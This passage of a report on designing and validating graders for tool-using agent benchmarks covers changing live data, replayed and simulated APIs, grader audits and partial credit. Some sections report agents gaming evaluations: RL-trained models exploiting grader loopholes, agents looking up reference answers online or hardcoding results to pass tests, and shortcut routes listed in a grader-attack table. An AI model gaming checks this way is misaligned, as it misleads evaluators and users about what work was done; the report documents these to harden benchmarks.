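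Builders can also limit how much of the score a judge decides. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, only ten of the 100 tasks have a judged criterion, and these criteria carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. Within those ten tasks, the judge's share ranges from 2% to 25%. If a benchmark requires 90 points to pass a task, a judged criterion worth 25 points could by itself fail an otherwise perfect file, while one worth 10 points or fewer could not.

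## How can answers be graded when the live data keep changing?

A grader compares an agent's values with reference answers, and on a live service those answers go out of date. Suppose a task asks how many stars a GitLab project has, meaning how many users have bookmarked it. The numbers below are invented.

| Event | Time | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| The builder writes the task | 1 March | 2,410 |
| The agent calls the API | 20 April, 14:05 | 2,437 |
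| The grader runs | 20 April, 15:00 | 2,438 |

An agent that reports 2,437 stars has answered correctly, but an exact comparison with either of the other counts would mark it wrong. A 2% tolerance would solve the problem for star counts but not for a weather forecast, which can change by several degrees as the day approaches. Data can also change during a run. If someone adds a commit between two of the agent's calls, the API's replies may contradict each other.

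In SkillCraft, 24 of the 126 tasks belong to the four families with constantly changing data. Benchmark builders can avoid this grading problem by leaving such data out. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) requires answers that do not change over time, so a program can grade them with simple string processing. But leaving out changing data also removes the best way to check whether an agent called the API at all.

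### Fetching the reference again

A builder who keeps live data can write a reference script for each task that makes the calls a correct agent would make and computes the answer. The grader runs the script as soon as the agent finishes. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) say in *Agent-Diff* that live services require this kind of retrieval, and they list the 2025 benchmark MCP-Universe as one that uses it.

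Running the script before and after the agent runs makes the comparison fairer. If the script returns 2,436 stars before the run and 2,438 after, the grader can accept anything from 2,436 to 2,438. If text changes between the two runs, the grader can accept either version.

This method adds requests. In a comparison the size of SkillCraft's, fetching one reference per run would raise the load on Genderize from 1,344 names to 2,688, above its free monthly allowance of 2,500. If the service goes down before the grader runs, the grader has no reference. The builder also has to save every reference, because they can't fetch last month's star count later to regrade an old file. If the script uses the agent's own wrappers, it repeats their mistakes. For example, a wrapper that returns only the first 20 branches gives the agent and the grader the same wrong count.

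Some builders update the reference answers by hand instead, which takes continuing work. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly, used to grade some test categories, including one for REST APIs, by executing the calls. According to its release notes on SourceForge, version 1.2 updated the REST category's reference answers, and version 1.3 retired all the executable categories.

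The entry gives no reason for the retirement. Outdated answers are a plausible one, since the maintainers had already needed to update them, but the decision was not limited to the REST category. The leaderboard still uses some live data. According to its README, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, users still need a key for SerpAPI, a search service, to run the web search tests.

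### Recording and replaying replies

Recording the API's replies eliminates drift. A program between the wrappers and the service saves each reply under a key made of the endpoint and its arguments. When another agent makes the same request, the program returns the saved reply, so every agent gets the same star count and the reference answer stays correct.

The best-documented example is *StableToolBench*, which repaired the 2023 ToolBench collection. *StableToolBench* had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to ToolBench's APIs, and only 44.4% succeeded. Most of the rest failed because the API was unavailable, and some because it refused access. The paper also reran four of the original methods, and all passed fewer tasks than ToolBench's paper had reported.

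Their replacement server first looks for a saved reply to each request. If there is none, it tries the real API, and if that fails, it has GPT-4 Turbo generate a simulated reply from the API's documentation and up to five real examples. It saves whatever it returns. After the researchers removed invalid records, the store held about 165,000 replies.

The store answered about 97% of requests from methods whose earlier calls it contained, but only 76% to 91% of requests from newer models. An earlier version, with 92% as many records, answered only about 35% of requests from each group. The last 8% of records probably mattered so much because they came from runs on the same test tasks. A store mainly covers the calls that past agents made, so an agent that works differently gets more live or invented replies than earlier agents did.

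If a benchmark has only a few narrow tools, its builders can save replies to nearly every request in advance. SkillCraft's `get_commits` takes a project and a limit, so with limits from 1 to 100, an agent could make 500 different requests about five projects. If the wrapper always loads 100 commits and cuts the list to the requested length, five saved replies are enough. Replies to free-text searches are much harder to save in advance, because agents can phrase a query in countless ways.

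The builder still has to decide what to return when no saved reply matches the agent's request. A live reply may contradict the saved ones. Returning an error for a reasonable request is unfair unless the prompt or the tool's description states which inputs are valid.

Recorded API responses go out of date. An agent that looks up today's date and asks for this week's earthquakes will request a week that isn't in the recording, so the prompt has to state the recording date. Models trained after that date may have learned the answers. Some services also limit how long data may be stored, and REST Countries sets the limit at three days.

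### Simulated services

According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), most benchmarks for tool use simulate their APIs because real interfaces are unstable. The simulator can be a language model that writes plausible replies or a program that behaves like the service.

Language models can imitate APIs convincingly. In a test for *StableToolBench*, three annotators compared real and simulated replies from 70 APIs and could not reliably tell which were real. A human checker judged 45 of 50 simulated replies reasonable, given the documentation. The server that replaced the live APIs also kept scores almost unchanged when the researchers disabled half of the working tools. Without it, scores fell considerably.

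But these tests measure whether replies are plausible, and the researchers explicitly accept an invented temperature if it is reasonable. Plausible replies suit ToolBench, where a language model judges whether the answer fulfils the instruction. They are risky for a benchmark that checks exact values, because one simulated reply could put the Margarita in a category and the next could leave it off that category's list. The grader would have to use the invented replies as its reference, even when they contradict each other.

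The provider may also update the model behind the simulator. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) addresses this with a model fine-tuned on recorded calls to imitate more than 7,000 APIs, which a builder can keep unchanged for years. *ParaTool* (2026) tests its method on StableToolBench and credits the benchmark's combination of saved and simulated replies with making results more reproducible.

A programmed replica gives consistent replies but takes more work to build. APIFlow-Bench uses simulated services of this kind, and Pysklo and colleagues built replicas of Slack (messaging), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar for a benchmark of 224 tasks. The agent writes code that sends requests to the services' usual addresses, and the surrounding program redirects them to a replica with its own database. Every run of a task starts from the same data.

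### Comparing the service before and after

Pysklo and colleagues grade the changes an agent makes to the database. Their program copies the database before and after the run and lists the records the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task has assertions about this list. In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled copy and tag the other. The grader can check that the misfiled copy was deleted and the other was tagged.

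The grader ignores fields that differ in every run, such as the time of the last update. Any other change that the assertions don't cover reduces the task's score to zero. An agent that deletes both copies therefore scores zero, even if it added the tag first. If there are no such changes, the agent earns one point for each assertion it satisfies, and its benchmark score is the share of available points it earns across all tasks.

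Without API documentation, the nine models' scores ranged from 38.0 for Llama 4 Scout, which passed 29% of tasks, to 88.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which passed 76%. The middle of the ranking is less certain because the published figures are inconsistent. No single weighting of the four services produces the overall scores of both Qwen3-VL and Grok 4.1 Fast.

Adding the documentation for the relevant service raised the pass rate by seven points on average. Scores rose most, by 19.0 points, on tasks that need the Box Hubs API, which Box introduced in July 2025, after most of the models were trained. They rose by 3.4 points on the other Box tasks. A replica frozen before July 2025 would lack the Hubs endpoints, so replicas need updating too, though the builder can choose when.

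Pysklo and colleagues checked their replicas by sending identical requests to the real services and comparing the fields, data types, page format and error codes. They aimed for equivalence only on the requests their tasks need. An agent that explores without documentation may send other requests, and the replica could reject one that the real service accepts. The replicas also seem to test little of how agents handle temporary failures, because agents waited and retried in only 0.3% of the runs where they tried to recover.

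The before-and-after comparison doesn't work for a read-only API because the agent changes no data. A builder can still run a local copy of the service if the operator publishes the data or code, as PokéAPI and Open-Meteo do.

### Checking the file against the agent's log

When an agent only reads data, the replies it received can serve as the reference. For the GitLab task, the grader works in four steps:

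1. The wrapper saves every request and reply with the time.
2. The grader looks for the requests the task needs, such as one for the right project.
3. It takes the star count from the reply and recomputes any totals or averages.
4. It compares these values with the file.

If the log and the file both contain 2,437 stars, the answer is correct, even if the count changes later. Grading against the log requires no extra requests and lets the builder regrade old runs at any time. It also catches agents that answer from memory, because their logs lack the necessary request. It is usually the best choice for read-only tasks on changing data.

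The main drawback is a more complicated grader. Several endpoints may return the same value, so the grader has to recognise all of them. The builder also has to record replies in the wrapper, because replies received by a saved script never reach the conversation. And the grader must check the arguments of each call. Otherwise, if an agent looked up Guinea-Bissau instead of Guinea, its wrong answer would match the log.

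Some checks need no reference answer. In an earthquake report, every magnitude should be at or above the requested minimum, every date should fall in the requested week, and the stated average should match the listed values. These checks find errors in filtering and arithmetic, but a file of invented earthquakes could pass them all, so they work best as an addition to the log.

### Fixing the conditions instead of the answer

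Some requests have many correct answers, and these change over time. In one *EverydayBench* task, for example, agents must find a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the conditions for success before any agent runs, an average of 7.6 per task, and leave the choice of bag to the agent.

In a task about renting a home, the agent recommends one to three properties. A program recalculates the costs and checks them against the user's limits. The grader then retrieves the listing pages the agent cited to check whether they support the stated rent and availability. A language model uses these findings and a rubric to score each part of the result from 1 to 5.

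The same work can lose points over time because the grader reads the pages as they are at grading time. Huang and colleagues graded one set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times, and the average score fell from 68.98% at first to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30. Random variation in the judge is unlikely to explain the drop, since five repeated gradings of another set of outputs differed by less than one point.

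They also ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and graded each set of runs promptly. Scores showed no systematic decline, and the agents' ranking stayed the same. Comparisons are therefore reasonably stable if every agent is graded soon after its run. Grading an agent's outputs a month late would have lowered its score by about 7.6 points, even though the outputs were unchanged.

An outdated result is less useful to the person who acts on it, as Huang and colleagues argue, but an agent cannot know in April what a page will contain in May. Saving the cited pages during the run would let the grader distinguish claims that were wrong from claims that became outdated later.

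Public APIs suit tasks with several valid answers. A prompt could ask for any three cities from a list where the forecast for Saturday is dry and above 15°C. The grader would check the chosen cities against the forecasts in the agent's log and accept any valid choice.

### What SkillCraft probably does

Chen and colleagues rely on stable endpoints, which they select, and on grading rules written by hand for each task. They don't explain where the reference values for changing data come from, or whether anyone updates them.

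In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only seven of the 126 tasks in the base mode, so it passed at least 17 of the 24 tasks on constantly changing data. The graders for those tasks therefore cannot have depended heavily on old values. They may fetch new references, check mostly the format, or concentrate on fields that rarely change. If they check mostly the format, the 50 points for accuracy are much easier to earn in these families than in the others. Anyone who reuses a family should first read its grader to see which method it uses.

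### When the service fails

An outage can make a good agent look bad, but a builder can identify most of these cases from the log. Status codes of 500 and above, and requests that never get a reply, usually point to the service. A 400 usually points to the agent's input. A 429 is ambiguous, because the agent may have sent too many requests or the builder may have run too many tasks in parallel. The builder can settle many unclear cases by sending a request known to work. If that fails too, the service is probably at fault.

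Retries in the wrapper keep brief failures out of the score, but the waiting time should not count toward the run's time limit. Under SkillCraft's 60-minute limit, for example, a slow service can lower an agent's score.

Longer outages affect whole runs, and they affect long tasks more because those tasks send more requests. Suppose an agent would normally pass 45 of 50 easy tasks and 35 of 50 hard ones, and an outage ruins ten hard runs, seven of which would have passed. If the ruined runs count as failures, the agent's hard-task score falls to 28 of 50 while its easy-task score stays at 45.

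| Treatment of the ten runs | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 73 of 100 | 73% |
| Exclude them | 73 of 90 | 81% |
| Rerun them | 80 of 100 on average | 80% |

Counting the runs as failures would put the agent seven points behind an equally good one tested a day later. Excluding them slightly inflates the score, because the remaining tasks are easier on average. Rerunning them gives the right result but costs more and delays the evaluation.

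Reruns can also hide an agent's own failures. Huang and colleagues discard any attempt that hits a timeout or an execution error and rerun the task until an attempt finishes cleanly. Suppose an agent passes 70% of its runs, fails 10% and times out on the other 20%. It would score 88%, because the timed-out runs are dropped and it passes 70 of every 80 that remain. Builders can avoid this by rerunning a task only when the log shows that the service failed. Huang and colleagues are more cautious about failures during grading. If the grader cannot open a cited page, it marks the claim as unverified instead of false.

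Outages can also distort SkillCraft's comparison of its two modes. In Skill Mode, a checking program rejects a saved script if more than half of its output fields are "Unknown", "None" or 0. If a service returns empty replies for a few minutes, the program could reject a correct script, which cannot happen in the base mode.

Retries and reruns do not help when an API shuts down permanently, as the old REST Countries versions did, and a replacement API may return different data. Until the builder has repaired the six country tasks, the fairest way to compare models is to exclude those tasks for every model, including those tested before the shutdown, and recalculate all scores on the remaining 120 tasks.

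## How does a builder find out whether the grader is right?

A grader can reject correct work (a false negative) or accept work that is wrong or that the agent never did (a false positive). Suppose a task asks how many branches a GitLab project has, and the builder's reference script reads only the first page of results. The grader's expected answer is then 20, so an agent that reads every page and reports 300 fails. If a task asks which of three cities will be warmest on Saturday, an agent that guesses without requesting a forecast passes one time in three.

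The two errors push the average score in opposite directions, so the average can look plausible even when many verdicts are wrong. To find the wrong verdicts, a builder has to test the grader on outputs whose correct verdict is already known.

### Three submissions with known verdicts

APIFlow-Bench's generator runs three tests on every grader, and none of them needs a language model:

1. A blank submission must fail.
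2. The reference solution must pass.
3. If the generator corrupts the evidence for any one check, the submission must fail.

In an example from Wan and colleagues, an agent has to report a weather station's latest reading and the code that identifies it. A grader that checks only whether some code is present would correctly fail the blank submission and pass the reference solution. But it would also accept a made-up code, which only the third test reveals. If a grader fails a test, the generator redesigns the grader once and retests it.

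These tests cover only the submissions that someone thought to try. If the builder misread the API, the reference solution and the grader will probably contain the same mistake, so the grader will accept the faulty solution.

### Showing that a task can be solved

APIFlow-Bench accepts a subtask only if a strong model solves it in at least three of ten attempts. This rule also tests the grader, because a subtask whose grader rejected every honest attempt would never be accepted. The threshold is loose, since a subtask that the model solves 30% of the time has a 62% chance of being accepted, and one that it solves 10% of the time has a 7% chance.

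The same grader decides whether those attempts succeeded, so this test cannot detect false positives. A model that finds a shortcut past the intended work will clear the threshold easily. The test also removes tasks that are fair but too hard for the strong model.

Hints avoid the second problem. For AutomationBench, Shepard and Salimans wrote a hint sheet for each task that named the endpoints to call and gave clues about the parameters, but not their values. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 1.5% of the tasks without hints, while small models such as Haiku solved around 80% to 100% with them. The tasks were therefore mostly solvable, and the difficulty was in finding the right calls. Keren and colleagues automated a similar test by giving an agent the reference calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden.

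### Values that prove a call was made

The simplest way to grade an answer is to search it for the expected text. This can reject a correct answer written as "48,210" when the expected text is "48210", or accept a wrong answer that happens to contain the right digits. APIFlow-Bench instead requires a run to pass two separate checks.

The first looks for a canary, a distinctive value that the simulated service returns only if the agent makes the right call. For the weather station, the canary could be the reading's code, `telem-9f3a-2201`. The grader searches the agent's workspace for it and traces it back to the reply it came from. Wrong routes return different values, such as other numbers from an outdated endpoint or a rounded figure from a summary endpoint.

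The second check compares the agent's final answer, a short JSON object, with the reference field by field. It compares values according to each field's type, so 48210, "48,210" and "$48,210" all match. An agent that fetches the right data but only writes "The live reading is about 63.5" passes the first check and fails the second because it left out the code and the JSON.

A builder can add a canary in the wrapper, since the public service itself is outside their control. The cocktail wrapper could attach a random receipt code to each recipe, and the prompt could ask the agent to copy the code into the file. Because the codes change with every run, a model cannot have learned them in training. But an agent could copy the codes and still fill in the glasses and categories from memory, so the grader should also compare those values with the logged API replies.

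### Attacking the grader

Wan and colleagues also asked a reviewer who had not built the grader to look for correct solutions that it rejected and wrong ones that it accepted. Six attempts succeeded.

| Fault | Error | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The grader required status code 200, but the service returned 201 when it created a record | Rejected correct work | Accept both codes |
| The grader required "USD", but the agent had no source for the currency | Rejected correct work | Compare only the number |
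| A summary endpoint gave the total, so the agent did not have to read every page | Accepted unearned work | Remove the total and put a marker on the last page |
| The agent could copy the graded value from a payload without fetching it | Accepted unearned work | Use a value that appears only on the right path |
| One guessed address led directly to the final value | Accepted unearned work | Use an identifier that nobody can guess |
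| The agent could read a value before the step that should have produced it | Accepted unearned work | Make the value available only after that step |

After each repair, the researchers reran the attack and an honest solution to confirm that the attack now failed and the honest solution still passed. The audit also found faults that the automated tests had missed. The researchers don't report how many attacks the reviewer tried, so the audit shows what kinds of fault to expect but not how common they are.

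Two of these faults can easily occur with real services. GitLab, for example, usually reports the total number of results in its HTTP headers, so an agent that can read them may not need to page through the results. This is a fault only if the task is meant to test paging, because an agent that finds a quicker legitimate route has done what the user asked.

A model can also search for loopholes in the grader. Shepard and Salimans trained models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them whenever the grader passed a run. Models trained this way tend to find whatever earns the reward, and these runs exposed several tricks that the researchers then blocked. They also added checks for things that must not happen, because an agent could otherwise email a whole company to be sure of reaching the right person.

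### Comparing two graders

APIFlow-Bench also has a model judge, which checks units, decimal places and whether the agent really obtained its values. The judge's verdicts do not affect the scores. On 935 runs of the 20-subtask chains, the judge and the programmed grader agreed 733 times (78.4%). In 198 of the 202 disagreements, the programmed grader failed a run that the judge rated defensible. In the other four, it passed a run that the judge rated doubtful.

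The comparison shows that the programmed grader is stricter than the judge, but not that it is more accurate. Wan and colleagues report no human verdicts on the disputed runs and warn against treating the comparison as evidence of validity. If people sided with the judge on all 198 disputed runs, the average pass rate would rise by 21 percentage points. The 733 agreements are also weak evidence of accuracy, because both graders could accept the same unearned answer.

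Results from other benchmarks suggest that both graders make mistakes. OmniStepBench's judge gave credit for work that agents had not done, so some of the 198 runs probably deserved to fail. But programmed graders can be too strict. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026) compared experts' verdicts with those of its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which relies mainly on programmed checks. The verdicts matched on 401 of 420 runs, and Tool-Veritas failed the other 19, which the experts considered successful. APIFlow-Bench's builders would learn more from a human review of even 50 randomly chosen disputed runs than from the agreement rate.

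### How often published graders are wrong

Vaghasiya and colleagues also had three experts review 496 runs from four established tool-use benchmarks. The experts disagreed with 92 (18.5%) of the official verdicts. The error rate ranged from 9.8% for τ²-Bench to 30.5% for LiveMCPBench, which uses a model judge.

In one τ²-Bench run, a user asked to cancel two flights and wanted to know the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader searched for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another run, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the user to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the grader expected an unchanged database. Eight of the 11 grading errors in τ²-Bench were false negatives and three were false positives. Almost 10% of the verdicts were wrong, but correcting them all would raise the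 score by only 4.5 points because the two kinds of error partly cancel out.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They concluded that the grader had rejected correct work in 10.7% of the runs and that a broken task had caused the failure in another 4.7%. WebArena, which grades partly by matching text, had wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while WorkArena, which checks specific database fields, had wrongly rejected none of 24. The samples are small, but they suggest that comparing fields is more reliable than searching text.

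That audit covered only failures, so it could not find false positives. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found some in WebArena, where flaws in the text matching inflated scores by 5.2%. Text matching can therefore be both too strict and too lenient within one benchmark.

Zhu and colleagues also tested τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, with an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a GPT-4o agent (35%), because some tasks ask for something impossible and the correct outcome is no change. Running a blank submission on every task would have exposed this. They turned such findings into a checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had flaws in their tasks.

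### Using models as auditors

Experts took 89 hours to review the 496 runs, or about 11 minutes each. A model can check a task's documents much faster. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to look for contradictions between each task's instructions, reference solution, grader and environment settings. An audit of 50 tasks with five models cost less than $15.

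This method found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 tasks, that the benchmark's creators confirmed, even though nine subject experts had helped review it. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but the grader searched for the drugs' names. A public API task can easily have the same fault, for example if the prompt asks for country codes and the grader expects names.

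Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks from the 23 benchmarks for agents and tool use. These are rough estimates. Only 41% to 58% of the auditor's findings exactly matched lists of known defects in three benchmarks, although some of the others may have been real defects missing from those lists. A builder can use a model to list suspected faults, but a person should confirm each one before changing the grader.

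### Tools that report false success

A correct grader can still give a wrong verdict if the tools it relies on return false reports of what they did. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares tools' descriptions with what their code does. In MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's records, a request to write data writes nothing but returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully", which the grader uses as evidence.

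MedAgentBench deliberately leaves out the writing step. Its paper documents this, but the agent is not told. The success rate on tasks that require a write therefore shows how often agents sent a correct request, but does not measure whether they would notice a failed write. A task that creates a post on JSONPlaceholder would have the same limit.

Read-only tools can have a related fault. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a tool in another benchmark, MM-ToolSandbox, with a documented sorting option that has no effect. An agent that uses the option correctly would get a list in the wrong order. Calling each wrapper twice, with different values for one parameter, usually reveals whether the wrapper ignores that parameter. For example, if `get_commits` returns the same list for limits of 5 and 20, either the project has five or fewer commits or the wrapper ignores the limit.

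### Reading the logs

A run's log can show whether an agent earned its pass. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (ICLR 2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues collected 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for suspicious behaviour. In eight cases, an agent had found the reference answer online, either in the benchmark's published dataset or in a paper. Other agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

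An agent that writes its own code and has open internet access can look up the reference file, so the builder should keep the reference answers private or block every address except the API's. An agent that can only call five cocktail tools cannot look up the file.

The logs also showed that one agent's program for τ-bench's airline tasks included examples copied from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and reading a few logs from a small trial first would have been cheaper.

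Logs also help a builder review failed runs. On three of the benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure, but those are the runs to check first.

### Testing the grader of a cocktail task

A builder can combine these methods on a hard SkillCraft-style task with five cocktails and five values for each, including the glass. This example uses the weights that Chen and colleagues describe as typical and counts 90 points or more as a pass.

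1. Someone who didn't write the task lists every value that the grader checks and finds the sentence in the prompt that asks for it. This catches fields with no stated rule, such as the estimated preparation time.
2. The builder calls each wrapper with several inputs and compares its replies with the raw replies from TheCocktailDB.
3. The builder grades the files in the table below.
4. A strong agent attempts the task ten times. If fewer than three attempts pass, the builder reads the logs and tries again with hints. The agent also attempts the task without the data tools, to show which values it already knows.
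5. A second person, or an agent, tries to reach 90 points with as few API calls as possible.
6. Two people judge 25 passed and 25 failed runs without seeing the grader's verdicts. At 11 minutes a run, this takes each of them about nine hours. If none of the 25 passes turns out to be wrong, the true rate of wrong passes could still be as high as 11%.

| File | Correct verdict | Score | Grader's verdict |
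|---|---|---|---|
| Empty but valid JSON | Fail | 20 | Fail |
| Reference answer | Pass | 100 | Pass |
| Reference answer with the drinks in reverse order | Pass | 100 | Pass |
| Details of the Mojito and the Negroni swapped | Fail | 80 | Fail |
| Every value invented | Fail | 50 | Fail |
| All five glasses wrong | Fail | 90 | Pass |

The scores assume that the grader matches drinks by name and that all the swapped values differ. Matching by position would lower the reversed file to 60 points, and ignoring which drink a value belongs to would raise the swapped file to 100.

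The last file shows a fault that the first two tests cannot, which is that an agent can get the glass wrong for every drink and still pass. This grader would fail APIFlow-Bench's third test because the glass check cannot fail a run on its own. The builder could require at least four correct values out of five in each field, in addition to the 90 points. A file with one wrong value in each field would still pass, while the file with five wrong glasses would fail. After the change, the builder grades all six files again, because a repair can introduce a new error.

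## Should results be reported as partial credit or as pass and fail?

A grader with several criteria returns one result for each, and the builder must choose how to combine them. Partial credit is the weighted average of those results. A strict pass rate is the share of runs that meet every required criterion. A builder can calculate both from the same runs, and the two scores often rank different agents first.

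Of the 18 benchmarks that *AgentTime* draws its tasks from, 11 define a pass and seven give only a score. Chen and colleagues report SkillCraft results only as the share of runs that reach the 90-point threshold. Kimi-K2-Thinking failed 71 of the 126 tasks in the base mode, but the published results don't show whether it scored 88 or 10 on them.

### The case for partial credit

Partial credit separates runs that fail at different points, whereas pass/fail scoring records them all as the same result. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* describes three runs of the same sales analysis task that all failed the official test. Judging by their logs, they met three, five and nine of the task's nine requirements. With the failed official test counted as a tenth item, they scored 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90.

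Partial credit also picks up changes that don't affect whether a run passes. The same study compared 1,946 pairs of runs, one with access to a written procedure for the work and one without. In 879 pairs, both runs passed or both failed. With the procedure, the partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%. Two runs by the same agent differ by chance, so some of these changes are probably noise.

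Partial credit is especially useful for comparing weak agents, whose pass rates are all close to zero. *MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a Mac desktop and includes 140 tasks that span several applications. Each of these tasks has two to seven checkpoints, and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. For example, a task to create a calendar with three events has four checkpoints, one for the calendar and one for each event. UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each passed two of the 140 tasks (1.4%), but the larger model scored 12.9% on the checkpoints and the smaller one 8.9%.

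Checkpoints can also show where an agent fails. Fu and colleagues label each checkpoint by the ability it tests. GPT-5.4, working only with screenshots, mouse and keyboard, met 97.7% of the checkpoints on file operations but only 55.0% of those that required outside information. A developer can act on this breakdown more easily than on the model's pass rate of 48.6%.

Partial credit is less sensitive than pass/fail to faulty checks. Suppose a task has six checks, and each independently rejects correct work 2% of the time. An agent that does everything right would average 98% under partial credit but pass only 89% of its runs.

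### The case for pass and fail

A nearly correct result can be useless. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) has 362 office tasks in which the agent finds work that is already half done, outdated or contradictory. In one task, the next step listed for a release in Seattle is out of date. The agent has to retire it, create the correct one and add a matching calendar event. Agents often retired the old step and stopped, leaving the team with no next step, or added the new one without retiring the old, leaving two that conflict. Both outcomes earn partial credit. No model fully solved more than 17.4% of the tasks of this kind.

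The highest-scoring run, which scored 0.90 on the sales analysis task, has the same problem. Its log contained evidence for all nine requirements, but the file it saved failed the official test, so a user would have received a defective file.

Partial scores also depend on how the builder divides the work into checkpoints. If an agent creates the calendar and adds two of the three events, it meets three of four checkpoints and scores 75%. With a single checkpoint for all three events, the same work would score 50%. The strict result is a fail in both cases. A builder who reports strict pass rates still has to decide which checks to require, but not how much each is worth.

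Easy criteria can inflate scores, as when an empty but valid file earns points in SkillCraft. Fu and colleagues ran two InternVL models in OpenClaw, a program that gives a model access to the computer's command line and applications. The models could not produce tool calls in the format OpenClaw needs, stopped after one step and passed no tasks. They still scored 4.9% on the multi-application tasks because some checkpoints only check that existing files and settings are intact, which is true even if the agent does nothing.

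If the two UI-TARS models received the same free points, they earned 8.0% and 4.0% through their own work. The larger model would then have earned twice as much as the smaller one, though its published score is only 45% higher. A check for damage works better as a condition for keeping points than as a source of points.

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, give another reason for using pass and fail as their main result. Their benchmark has 82 tasks that imitate the work of a research intern, such as reviewing a manuscript or checking a table against experiment logs, and a script runs several tests on each output. They worry that partial credit for individual steps could penalize a valid approach that the tests don't account for.

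That is a good argument against grading an agent's intermediate steps, but a weaker one for requiring every test of the final result to pass, because one faulty test then fails the whole run. The researchers acknowledge that their tests rely heavily on matching text patterns, which makes faulty tests more likely.

### One set of runs, two rankings

Lai and colleagues report both measures for seven models. Their partial-credit score is the weighted average of a task's checks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

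| Model | Strict pass rate | Rank | Partial credit | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 1 | 0.787 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.3% | 2 | 0.747 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.9% | 3 | 0.808 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 4 | 0.824 | 1 |
| o3 | 39.5% | 5 | 0.807 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7% | 6 | 0.788 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.9% | 7 | 0.740 | 7 |

The two rankings have little in common. Kendall's tau between them is only 0.14, far lower than for any change of weights in BankerToolBench. Several gaps between models are small enough to be due to chance, so the true disagreement may be smaller.

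The top two models swap places because GPT-5.3-Codex earns more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.6 on failed runs. If a passing run scores 1, Codex's failed runs averaged about 0.70 and Opus's about 0.61. The difference is larger on tasks that require the agent to repair outdated records. Opus fully solved 29.3% of these and Codex 13.0%, but their average scores were 0.498 and 0.676, so their failed repairs averaged about 0.29 and 0.63. Opus is the better choice for someone who needs finished repairs, while Codex leaves less work for someone who plans to check and complete them.

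An agent's pass rate depends on how its failed tests are spread across tasks. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks with six tests per task, and each fails 12 of the 60 tests. Both get 80% partial credit. If the first agent's failures are all in two tasks, it passes the other eight, while the second agent passes none if it fails at least one test in every task.

The research-intern tasks show a mild version of this. When both models ran in the same agent program, Hermes Agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 83.4% of the tests and DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 80.7%. But DeepSeek completed more of the tasks, 57.1% to Sonnet's 54.4%.

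### How close were the failed runs?

Partial credit is most useful if many failed runs were close to success. Wang and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and agent program. In every combination, the share of tests passed was higher than the share of tasks passed, by 19.1 to 35.9 percentage points. (Their text gives 21.7 as the smallest gap, but their table contains smaller ones.) Failed runs passed 52% to 66% of the tests on average, depending on the combination.

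In Wang and colleagues' study, failed runs missed an average of two or three of the six to seven tests in each task. Some failures were near misses, but these figures don't support the paper's conclusion that agents solve most of a failed task and fail a single test.

An agent can also earn a high partial score by meeting the less important requirements. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the last digits of all the results are identical. Only Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, detected the fabrication. Most agents overlooked it and found minor flaws in the paper's reproducibility. Such a review may meet most of a checklist, but it would mislead an editor who relied on it.

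In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on 200 long tasks on live websites, many based on people's real browsing histories. The tasks average 6.1 criteria, and a language model judges each criterion separately.

| Model | Criteria met on average | Tasks with all criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% |
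| Qwen-3.5-9B | 42.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% |

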